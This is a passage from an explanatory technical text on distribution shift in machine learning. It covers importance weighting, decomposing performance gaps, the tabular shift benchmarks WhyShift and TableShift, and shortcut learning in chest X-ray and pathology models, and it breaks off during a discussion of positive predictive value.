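The figure of 80.0% is useful in its own right, because calculating it takes no labels from the new site. The general method is importance weighting. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ in the source and target populations, and let $a(x)$ be the model's accuracy on that input. Under covariate shift, $a(x)$ is the same in both populations. The accuracy on the target population is then

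$$A_{\text{target}} = \sum_x q(x)\,a(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,a(x)$$

The second step multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, which turns an average over target cases into a weighted average over source cases, whose labels are available. Each source case gets the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. In the example, easy scans get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and hard scans a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Developers can also train the model to minimise this weighted error instead of the ordinary average error.

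Nobody can list these probabilities for images or for records with many columns. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input $x$ a probability $\pi(x)$ of coming from the target, the input's weight is $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$. A hard scan would get a probability of 0.75, which again gives a weight of 3.

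The method fails if the relation between input and label has changed. In the example, it predicts an accuracy of 80.0%, but the true accuracy is 73.2%. The 6.8-point error equals the loss attributed to the change in relation under the mix-first order.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that importance weighting can estimate performance less accurately than assuming nothing has changed. Their model predicted which subscribers would leave a music-streaming service, and they estimated its F1 score on new data without using the new labels. When they shifted the population towards less active users, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then imitated a failed database join by setting the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. The error of importance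 weighting rose to 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Many of the users with zero recorded activity were in fact active and unlikely to leave, but the weighting treated them like users who had really stopped listening.

Importance weighting also needs every kind of target case to occur in the source data. Suppose 20% of patients at a new hospital are children and the old hospital treated only adults. For children, $q(x)/p(x)$ divides by zero. In practice, the old data has no children to weight, so the estimate leaves them out. If the model is right on 90% of adults and 50% of children, its true accuracy at the new hospital is 82%, but the estimate is 90%.

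A handful of children in the old data would not help much. If they make up 0.1% of the old hospital's patients, each one gets a weight of 0.20/0.001 = 200. A sample of 1,000 old patients contains one child on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. If there is one, that child determines a fifth of the estimate, which moves by 20 points depending on whether the model happened to be right. The standard measure of how much information a weighted sample holds is its effective sample size:

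$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If a sample of 1,000 patients includes one child, the effective sample size is about 25, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 25 unweighted patients.

### A distribution shared by both populations

The lack of overlap is also a problem for splitting a gap. Nobody can say whether the relation between symptoms and disease changed for children if the old hospital never saw any. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the relation only on the kinds of case that both populations contain. They define a shared distribution $s(x)$, which is high where both populations have many cases and close to zero where either has few:

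$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

For easy scans in the example this is 0.8 × 0.4/1.2, or 0.267, and for hard scans it is 0.2 × 0.6/0.8, or 0.150. Dividing each value by their sum gives a shared distribution of 64% easy scans and 36% hard ones.

The gap then splits into three steps. Write $a_p(x)$ and $a_q(x)$ for the model's accuracy on input $x$ in the source and target populations, and $\mathbb{E}_p$, $\mathbb{E}_s$ and $\mathbb{E}_q$ for averages over the three distributions of inputs:

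$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[a_p]-\mathbb{E}_s[a_p]}_{\text{more of the familiar hard cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[a_p]-\mathbb{E}_s[a_q]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[a_q]-\mathbb{E}_q[a_q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

In the example, moving from the old mix to the shared mix lowers accuracy from 90.0% to 86.0%, a loss of 4.0 points. Switching to the new site's accuracies on the shared mix lowers it to 81.1%, so the changed relation accounts for 4.9 points. Moving to the new site's own mix lowers accuracy by the remaining 7.9 points. The 4.9 points for the changed relation fall between the 3.6 and 6.8 points from the two simple orders.

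The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases is blurred. Hard scans made up a fifth of the old site's cases, so they were hardly new to the model, yet the largest loss is counted in the "unfamiliar" part. Cai and colleagues accept that how a case is divided between the two mix terms may mean little. The choice of shared distribution is also a convention, but it has little effect here. Making $s(x)$ proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, which they also consider, would change the relation's share only from 4.9 to 4.7 points.

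The method avoids the enormous weights of ordinary importance weighting. To imitate the shared distribution, it weights source cases by $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$ and target cases by $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, and neither weight can exceed one before rescaling. The children in the earlier example would get almost no weight in the shared distribution, so any loss on them would appear in the "unfamiliar" part. The method needs labelled cases from the target population, but only enough to test a model, which is usually far fewer than training one takes.

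Cai and colleagues tested the method on American census data, using shifts they had created or selected so that they knew the causes. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under to predict whether a person had a job was 66% accurate on the general population, and the method attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar cases. Training on new data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In another version, the training data included older people but over-represented young people. The method then attributed more of the loss to familiar hard cases, and reweighting the existing data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

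Cai and colleagues also trained a model in West Virginia without information on education and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and a substantial part of the loss came from a change in the relation between the recorded features and employment. People with the same recorded features had different chances of employment in the two states, partly because their education differed. A changed relation can therefore result from a difference in the distribution of an unrecorded variable. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

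The split can also explain why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues used satellite images from later years to examine a method that trains a network to represent old and new images alike. The method reduced the loss from the changed mix of representations, as intended, but the relation between representation and label became less stable. The model did no better on the new images than one with standard training.

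### How often the relation changes in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), applied this decomposition to many natural shifts. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets from the American census and traffic records, mostly with one state or city as the source and another as the target. For each pair, they took the best version of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and measured how much of its loss of accuracy came from a change in the mix of inputs and how much from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

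Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these, the changed relation accounted for over half of the loss, and in 70.2% it accounted for over 60%. In the paper's introduction, they write that the relation is the main cause in 80% of pairs, without giving a threshold. The table shows the seven shifts they selected to represent different patterns.

| Prediction | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from changed relation |
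|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
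| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the shift in the last row because they found few natural ones in which the mix dominated. They argue that the relation changes often in tables because tables leave out so much information. The income data, for example, describe each person with only nine features. A photograph usually contains most of the information a person needs to label it, so they expect strong concept shift to be less common in images unless the labels are very noisy.

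The loss in Puerto Rico supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues searched for the groups in which the relation differed most, and found many college graduates in management, business and education. These jobs depend on communication, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency to the data, and the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature did not significantly improve transfer to South Dakota, so no single missing feature would repair every transfer.

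The 169 pairs are weaker evidence than that many pairs would usually be, because they come from a small number of datasets, overlap in their sources and targets, and include only large losses. Liu and colleagues point out that other fields, such as medicine, may show different types of shift. The same group enlarged the study in the August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the relation are still the most common kind of shift in that version, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

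Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached a seemingly different conclusion. They tested 19 methods on TableShift's 15 tasks, which have yes-or-no labels and come from health, finance, education and public policy. They included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models had a statistically significant performance gap. The best standard model's loss ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in another region, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer their next question correctly.

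Losses tended to be larger on tasks where label frequency changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. However, this correlation depends heavily on four tasks that had both the largest changes in label frequency and the largest losses. Together, a model's accuracy on source data and the change in label frequency explained about 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the loss and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

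The two results are compatible because they divide the same distribution in different ways. For example, the scan finding described earlier occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of those without it. In a screening programme where 5% of people have the disease, even someone with the finding is probably healthy, so a model trained there to maximise accuracy classifies everyone as healthy and is right 95% of the time. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same model is right 50% of the time.

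Splitting the loss by label attributes all 45 points to a change of mix, because the model is still right about every healthy person and wrong about every sick one, but there are more sick people. Splitting it by input, in the mix-first order, attributes only 9 points to the clinic's larger number of patients with the finding. The other 36 come from a changed relation between the finding and the illness, since a patient with the finding is now much more likely to be ill. A study that splits losses by input, as WhyShift does, would count most of the loss as concept shift, while one that tracks label frequencies, as TableShift does, would count it as label shift.

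A difference in label frequency is not enough to identify its cause either. Disease may be more common at a new hospital because its patients are older, which could be pure covariate shift. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in label frequency and acknowledge that this is looser than the usual definition.

They also tentatively suggest that covariate shift contributes more than concept shift to any loss that label frequencies don't explain, citing a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the inputs and changes in the model's predictions. This correlation is weak evidence about the cause of a loss, because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs and would change with them whether or not the relation between inputs and label had changed.

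### Tabular foundation models

The models in these two benchmarks learn each task from scratch. Since then, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL have become strong competitors. They train in advance on very large numbers of tables, most of them artificial. For a new task, they take the labelled training rows and the unlabelled test rows as a single input and predict the missing labels without further training.

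There is little reason to expect this design to handle a changed relation. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, explain that the labelled rows and the test rows in each practice table come from the same process, so the model learns to predict as if they always will. On their 14 datasets, a version of TabPFN trained on artificial tables that change over time lowered performance on shifted data by 1.4 points on average, perhaps because many of the shifts did not resemble the gradual changes it was trained on.

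*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks, although two of the models required too many resources to run on the largest task. AUC losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, and no model was consistently robust.

Loza and colleagues conclude that label shift matters most, but their results don't fit this. AUC fell most when predicting high blood lead levels in children from households at a different poverty level. It fell less on the loan-repayment task, their example of label shift. In TableShift the order was reversed, and accuracy fell by 22.6 points for loan repayment and 5.1 for lead. The choice of measure may explain the reversal, because label shift by itself changes accuracy but not AUC.

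Comparisons with older methods are mixed. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, used nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift and found XGBoost more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate shift and concept shift, though the difference was smaller under covariate shift. TabPFN v2 is now several releases old.

*Beyond IID* (2026) covers newer versions and 142 datasets. Some of its tests keep whole groups, such as hospitals or countries, out of the training data. The foundation models did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but they tended to fall behind traditional models on larger tables and on unseen groups. Unseen groups remained a significant disadvantage after the analysis accounted for table size. Part of this may come from the benchmark's design. The traditional models were tuned for each dataset and the foundation models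 were not, and TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially on grouped data without the benchmark's standard preprocessing. The study ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show how much performance any of them lost on a new group.

### Disagreement between labelling practices

Sometimes the relation between input and label changes because people label the same thing differently. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that this is a major reason why models that read chest X-rays transfer unevenly. They began with a puzzling result. A model trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland had the following AUCs on new images from there and on PadChest, a Spanish dataset:

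| Finding | NIH, United States | PadChest, Spain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

Performance held for masses, improved for pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and fell for nodules and infiltration. "Infiltration" is a loose term for a hazy or dense area in the lung, so doctors can easily use it differently. Cohen and colleagues reason that if differences in scanners or patients fully explained the loss, the model should not do so well on some findings and so badly on others.

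They then trained models on several large public collections, totalling over 200,000 X-rays, and tested each model on the other collections. Performance transferred best for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, and worst for infiltration.

Studies have also measured disagreement about labels directly. The NIH labels come from a program that reads radiologists' written reports. When other groups relabelled some of the same images, the F1 score between old and new labels was as low as 10% for pneumonia. Differences in scanners or patients can't explain this, because the images were identical. When three readers labelled one set of NIH images, they disagreed on 10% of them for airspace opacity and on 6% for nodules or masses.

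The programs that extract labels from reports are probably not the main cause. On another dataset, MIMIC-CXR, two such programs disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding. Cohen and colleagues put more weight on differences between radiologists, including how they were trained and what they judge worth mentioning in a report. Better label-extraction software would not remove those differences.

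The uneven transfer could also have a cause other than labels. A new scanner could blur small nodules but leave a large mass easy to see, which would lower performance on some findings and not others. The disagreement over relabelled images is stronger evidence that labels are a cause, but it comes mostly from the NIH collection and can't show how much of the loss in Spain came from labelling.

Cohen and colleagues conclude, controversially, that developers should not fine-tune a model on data from the hospital that will use it. Models trained on local data did better on local tests than models trained on larger outside collections, but the researchers suspect that the local models were learning local labelling habits. Whether this is a fault depends on what the label is for. If doctors at the hospital use "infiltration" in a particular sense and act on it, a model that learns that sense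 is more useful to them. But if the local labels are wrong more often, the model learns to repeat the errors, and its score improves without benefit to patients.

A hospital can test whether labelling differences explain a performance gap by having the same readers label a sample of images from both sites, using one written definition. If most of the gap disappears, it came from the labels rather than the model. The gap may also grow. When Cohen and colleagues tested how well their models detected fractures in NIH images that experts had relabelled by hand, every model did very poorly, although the models had done much better on test sets from their own collections.

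## Models that recognise where the data came from

A model can also do worse at a new hospital because it has learned to recognise the ones it was trained on. Suppose its training X-rays come from a lung hospital, where pneumonia is common, and a general clinic, where it is rare. The images differ by site in details such as the style of the letter that marks left or right. This lettering identifies the site and so helps predict pneumonia, and standard training favours any feature that reduces average error. The lettering works just as well on new X-rays from the same two sites, so the model scores highly in ordinary testing. At a third site, the lettering is absent or unrelated to pneumonia, and the model loses whatever performance came from it.

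Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the source population for reasons that do not hold in the target population.

### Why pooled test scores rise

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of A's patients and 1% of B's have the disease. A model ignores the lungs and gives every image from A a score of 1 and every image from B a score of 0. The AUC compares every sick patient with every healthy one, and ties count as half. The 310 sick and 1,690 healthy patients form 523,900 pairs:

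| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | Right |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | Tie |
| B | A | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | Wrong |

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{297{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}(210{,}000 + 9{,}900)}{523{,}900} \approx 0.78$$

Within either hospital, all patients get the same score, so every pair is tied and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The model is useless to both hospitals, since neither needs to rank its own patients against the other's.

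The same effect can inflate the score of a model with some real skill. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital and also scores every patient from A above every patient from B. Its pooled AUC is (297,000 + 0.75 × 219,900)/523,900, or about 0.88. Reporting only that figure would greatly overstate how well the model works at either hospital.

### Pneumonia at three American institutions

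In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this effect in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained a standard image-recognition network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. The table gives the networks' AUCs on held-out test images.

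| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on the other hospital's images than on their own. Both also scored lower on the Indiana images, but those drops could be due to chance. The Indiana set contains only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its AUCs are uncertain by 0.07 or 0.08 in either direction.

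The joint model's pooled AUC of 0.931 is the most misleading number in the table. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the joint model was about as good as the model trained on that hospital alone. If it kept its within-hospital AUCs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, its pooled AUC would be about 0.93, so telling the hospitals apart is enough to explain the high score.

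The joint model's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, the best of the three models there and slightly higher than its own AUC within either training hospital. Zech and colleagues count the drop from the pooled score as a significant failure to generalise, but the pooled score was too high, and adding a second training hospital did no visible harm to performance in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to identify the source of an image. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right were a strong clue, but most other regions of an NIH image were also enough to identify its source.

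Shortcuts can exist within one hospital too. Another network identified, without error, whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

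The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how common pneumonia was among patients sampled from two hospitals. Each of the five samples had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia frequency of 5%.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pooled AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
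| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled data. As the frequencies moved apart, the pooled AUC rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is hard to explain unless the models used the hospital to predict the disease. The AUC in Indiana fell, which suggests that the models also became worse at detecting pneumonia itself. This is less certain, because the 95% interval for the lowest Indiana result (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

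### COVID-19 and its near-perfect shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. This is the extreme case of the two-hospital example, with disease in 100% of one source and 0% of the other, so a model that recognises the source gets an AUC of 1. Some studies took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from children aged one to five, so a model could succeed by judging chest size.

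In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this practice by combining 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites with negative ones from the NIH. They also built a Valencia dataset, whose positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain and were published by the same research team. Models trained on the mixed dataset did well on new images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Valencia dataset.

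DeGrave and colleagues expected models trained on the Valencia data to have fewer shortcuts available, but these models also did well on their own test images and poorly on the mixed dataset. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods, so they could still differ in ways unrelated to the disease.

They used three methods to find out which features the models relied on. The first was saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also picked out left-right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, and the position of the shoulders.

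The second method used generative adversarial networks, which learn to alter an image until a second network can't distinguish it from a real image of another class. When these networks turned negative X-rays into positive ones, they made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect. They also changed the markers and the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 models usually classified the altered images as the new class, but this doesn't show how much the lungs and the borders each contributed to that response.

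DeGrave and colleagues got more direct evidence from editing the X-rays by hand. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. In each of these tests, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. These edits show that the markers and shoulders influenced the model's output, but results for individual images can't establish how much of its overall performance depended on them.

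In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the most obvious marks of their X-rays' source by cropping the images to the area around the lungs. They then trained models to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. A model trained on German COVID-19 images and American pneumonia images had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. The second score is worse than chance, plausibly because the marks the model associated with COVID-19 were more common in the new sources' pneumonia images. When both classes came from Valencia, the AUC was 0.96 on the same sources and 0.63 on others, so using more similar sources reduced the problem but did not solve it.

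### Marks that cropping leaves behind

Cropping doesn't hide where an X-ray came from, because the source affects the whole image. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 X-rays from each of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish, and trained networks to identify which collection each image came from. They gave all the images the same size and file format, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners, where most markers appear. The best network was right 99.28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With everything removed except the heart, the lungs and nearby vessels, it was still right 98.96% of the time. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect identification of the same four collections.

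A model could identify the source of the data with 88.6% accuracy from the outlines of the organs alone. Scanner settings can't easily explain this. Dack and Dai suggest that hidden differences between the patient groups may be involved, and differences in posture could also contribute. Standardising the equipment would therefore still leave the sources distinguishable.

Adding data from another source can make a model rely more on shortcuts if it introduces a correlation between source and disease. In *When More is Less*, Compton and Zhang (2023) trained models on combinations of four chest X-ray collections and nine labels. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on two hospitals was less accurate for the worst-performing group of patients across both hospitals than a model trained on only one of them, even though the second hospital made the training data more like the test data. Balancing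 the data so that the disease was equally common at both hospitals helped only in some cases.

### The medical centre in pathology models

Recent foundation models for pathology still encode which hospital supplied a slide. They learn patterns that recur across large numbers of unlabelled images, and these include a laboratory's stain as well as types of tissue. The model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called its representation. Developers then train a simple classifier on these representations for their own task.

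*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* tested how much these representations reveal, using 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres. From the representations of Phikon-v2, one of the models, a simple classifier identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. The centre also influenced the mistakes. When a method that compares each patch with its nearest neighbours confused breast and colon cancer, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours in Phikon-v2 came from the patch's own centre, compared with the 20% expected if the centre had no influence.

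A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop it, the hospital a patch came from could be predicted from the representations of 20 widely used models with 88–98% accuracy, and none of the 20 was fully robust. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did models that learned from written reports as well as images.

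Encoding the hospital is not the same as relying on it, though. A representation can contain both the hospital and the diagnosis, and a classifier trained on it may use only the diagnosis. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore measured which of the two has more influence. For each patch, let $d_{\text{tissue}}$ be its average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from other centres, and let $d_{\text{centre}}$ be its average distance to the five nearest patches from the same centre with a different tissue class. The margin is

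$$m = \frac{d_{\text{centre}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{centre}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

Suppose a tumour patch lies at an average distance of 0.3 from tumour patches at other hospitals and 0.2 from healthy patches at its own. Its margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.2, and the negative sign means that the hospital affects these distances more than the tumour does.

On Camelyon patches, Grisi and colleagues recovered both the tissue class and the centre from each of the 20 pathology models. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 93–99% for tissue and 91–100% for the centre. They excluded neighbours from the same slide, so near-identical patches can't explain the result. They also recovered the centre 91% of the time from a model trained on ordinary photographs, so recovering it doesn't require a model trained on pathology.

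The margins varied much more than these accuracies. The median margin was positive for 13 models and negative for seven. Every model had some patches for which the hospital mattered more. These patches made up 13% of the total for Virchow2 and 99% for Hibou-L.

To test whether the margin predicts real errors, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which the centre and the diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Models with higher median margins lost less performance. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets when the test patches came from the training centres, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from new ones. The weaker correlation at new centres makes sense, because a shortcut is only one possible source of error there.

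*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that several foundation models were fairly robust to controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when training included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with PathoROB's tests, in which the worst errors occur when the stain was linked to the diagnosis in training. A change of stain does less damage without that link. Developers can also reduce the hospital's influence through extra training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this raised PathoROB's robustness score for every model tested.

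### Other explanations for a drop

A model can score lower at a new hospital without having used a shortcut. The new patients may be harder to diagnose, or the labels may follow a different rule. X-rays from Mount Sinai, for instance, were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two institutions. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

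DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. The labels may also have meant different things, because X-rays in publications probably tend to show visible disease, while Valencia's positive labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with normal lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Together with the edited images, these results make a good case that the models used shortcuts, though other differences between the patients could still explain part of the gap.

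*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) provides weaker evidence. Harkness and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The models performed adequately on British patients, about as well as radiologists, but poorly on patients from other countries. This could be because the models learned features that identify British hospitals, but the foreign test data also differed in other ways.

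The test set from Granada in Spain had 426 positive X-rays, of which 76 showed no sign of COVID-19 and another 100 showed only mild disease. The models routinely failed on mild cases, so a large share of such patients would lower their scores even if they had not learned a shortcut. The definition of a positive case also differed. In the British data, a positive laboratory test could date from 14 days before the X-ray to 28 days after it, while in Granada the two had to be within 24 hours of each other. A fair test for shortcuts would compare patients of similar severity under a single definition.

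### Shortcuts that pass an external test

A good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because the same shortcuts may work there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would pass a test at any hospital where the X-rays include treated patients, but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

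The COVID-19 models may have used shortcuts of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as the original ones. Differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, since half was lost at the new source and some of the rest probably came from shared shortcuts. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the shared features contributed.

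Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspect that some sources share shortcuts. A model trained on Spanish COVID-19 images correctly classified 88% of the images from an American source, compared with 68% for a model trained on German images. But every patient from the American source had COVID-19, so a model that called more images positive would also do better. The comparison would need negative images from the same source to support their explanation.

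Better evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have identified specific shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a passage in an accompanying text. One shortcut is to choose a phrase near words from the question. For each of five shortcuts, they divided SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much accuracy fell on the second group. They then ranked the models by their average reliance on the five shortcuts.

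They then compared this ranking with the models' scores on five other question-answering datasets. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.70 for the in-distribution test on SQuAD. It was somewhat higher for three of the other datasets, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Someone who chose the model with the best score on NaturalQuestions could get one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model. The comparison may favour SQuAD a little, because Štefánik and colleagues also measured the shortcuts on SQuAD questions.

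Shared shortcuts are part of the explanation. The researchers trained new models on each of the outside datasets, and all of these models relied on at least some of the same shortcuts. Without the shortcuts, accuracy fell about five times as much for models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA as for a model trained on SQuAD. But TriviaQA was the best of the five datasets at exposing shortcuts in other models, so a dataset can still expose a shortcut in testing even if models trained on it learn that shortcut. The researchers suspect that unusual text formats made SearchQA and NaturalQuestions less informative. Testing on questions that a shortcut can't solve is more direct than using an outside dataset, but it works only for shortcuts that are already known.

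## Thresholds, base rates and calibration at a new site

A model that avoids shortcuts can rank patients at a new hospital as well as it did at the old one and still be less useful there. Doctors usually act not on a ranking but on an alert, which appears when a patient's score passes a threshold, or on a predicted risk, which they weigh against the harm of treating someone who isn't ill. When a disease is rarer or more common at the new hospital, the old threshold may no longer be suitable and the predicted risks may be too high or too low, even if the AUC is unchanged.

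### Positive predictive value

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the model's sensitivity ($Se$, the share of sick patients who trigger an alert), its specificity ($Sp$, the share of healthy patients who don't) and the prevalence of the disease ($\pi$). A random patient is sick and triggers an alert with probability $Se\,\pi$, and is healthy and triggers one with probability $(1-Sp)(1-\pi)$. Therefore

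$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients. At the first, where 10% of patients have the disease, the model flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 80/170, or 47%. At the second, where the prevalence is 2%, it flags 16 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so the PPV is 16/114, or 14%. The model detects the same share of sick patients at both hospitals, but staff must check about seven flagged patients to find one case at the second, compared with about two at the first.

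The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

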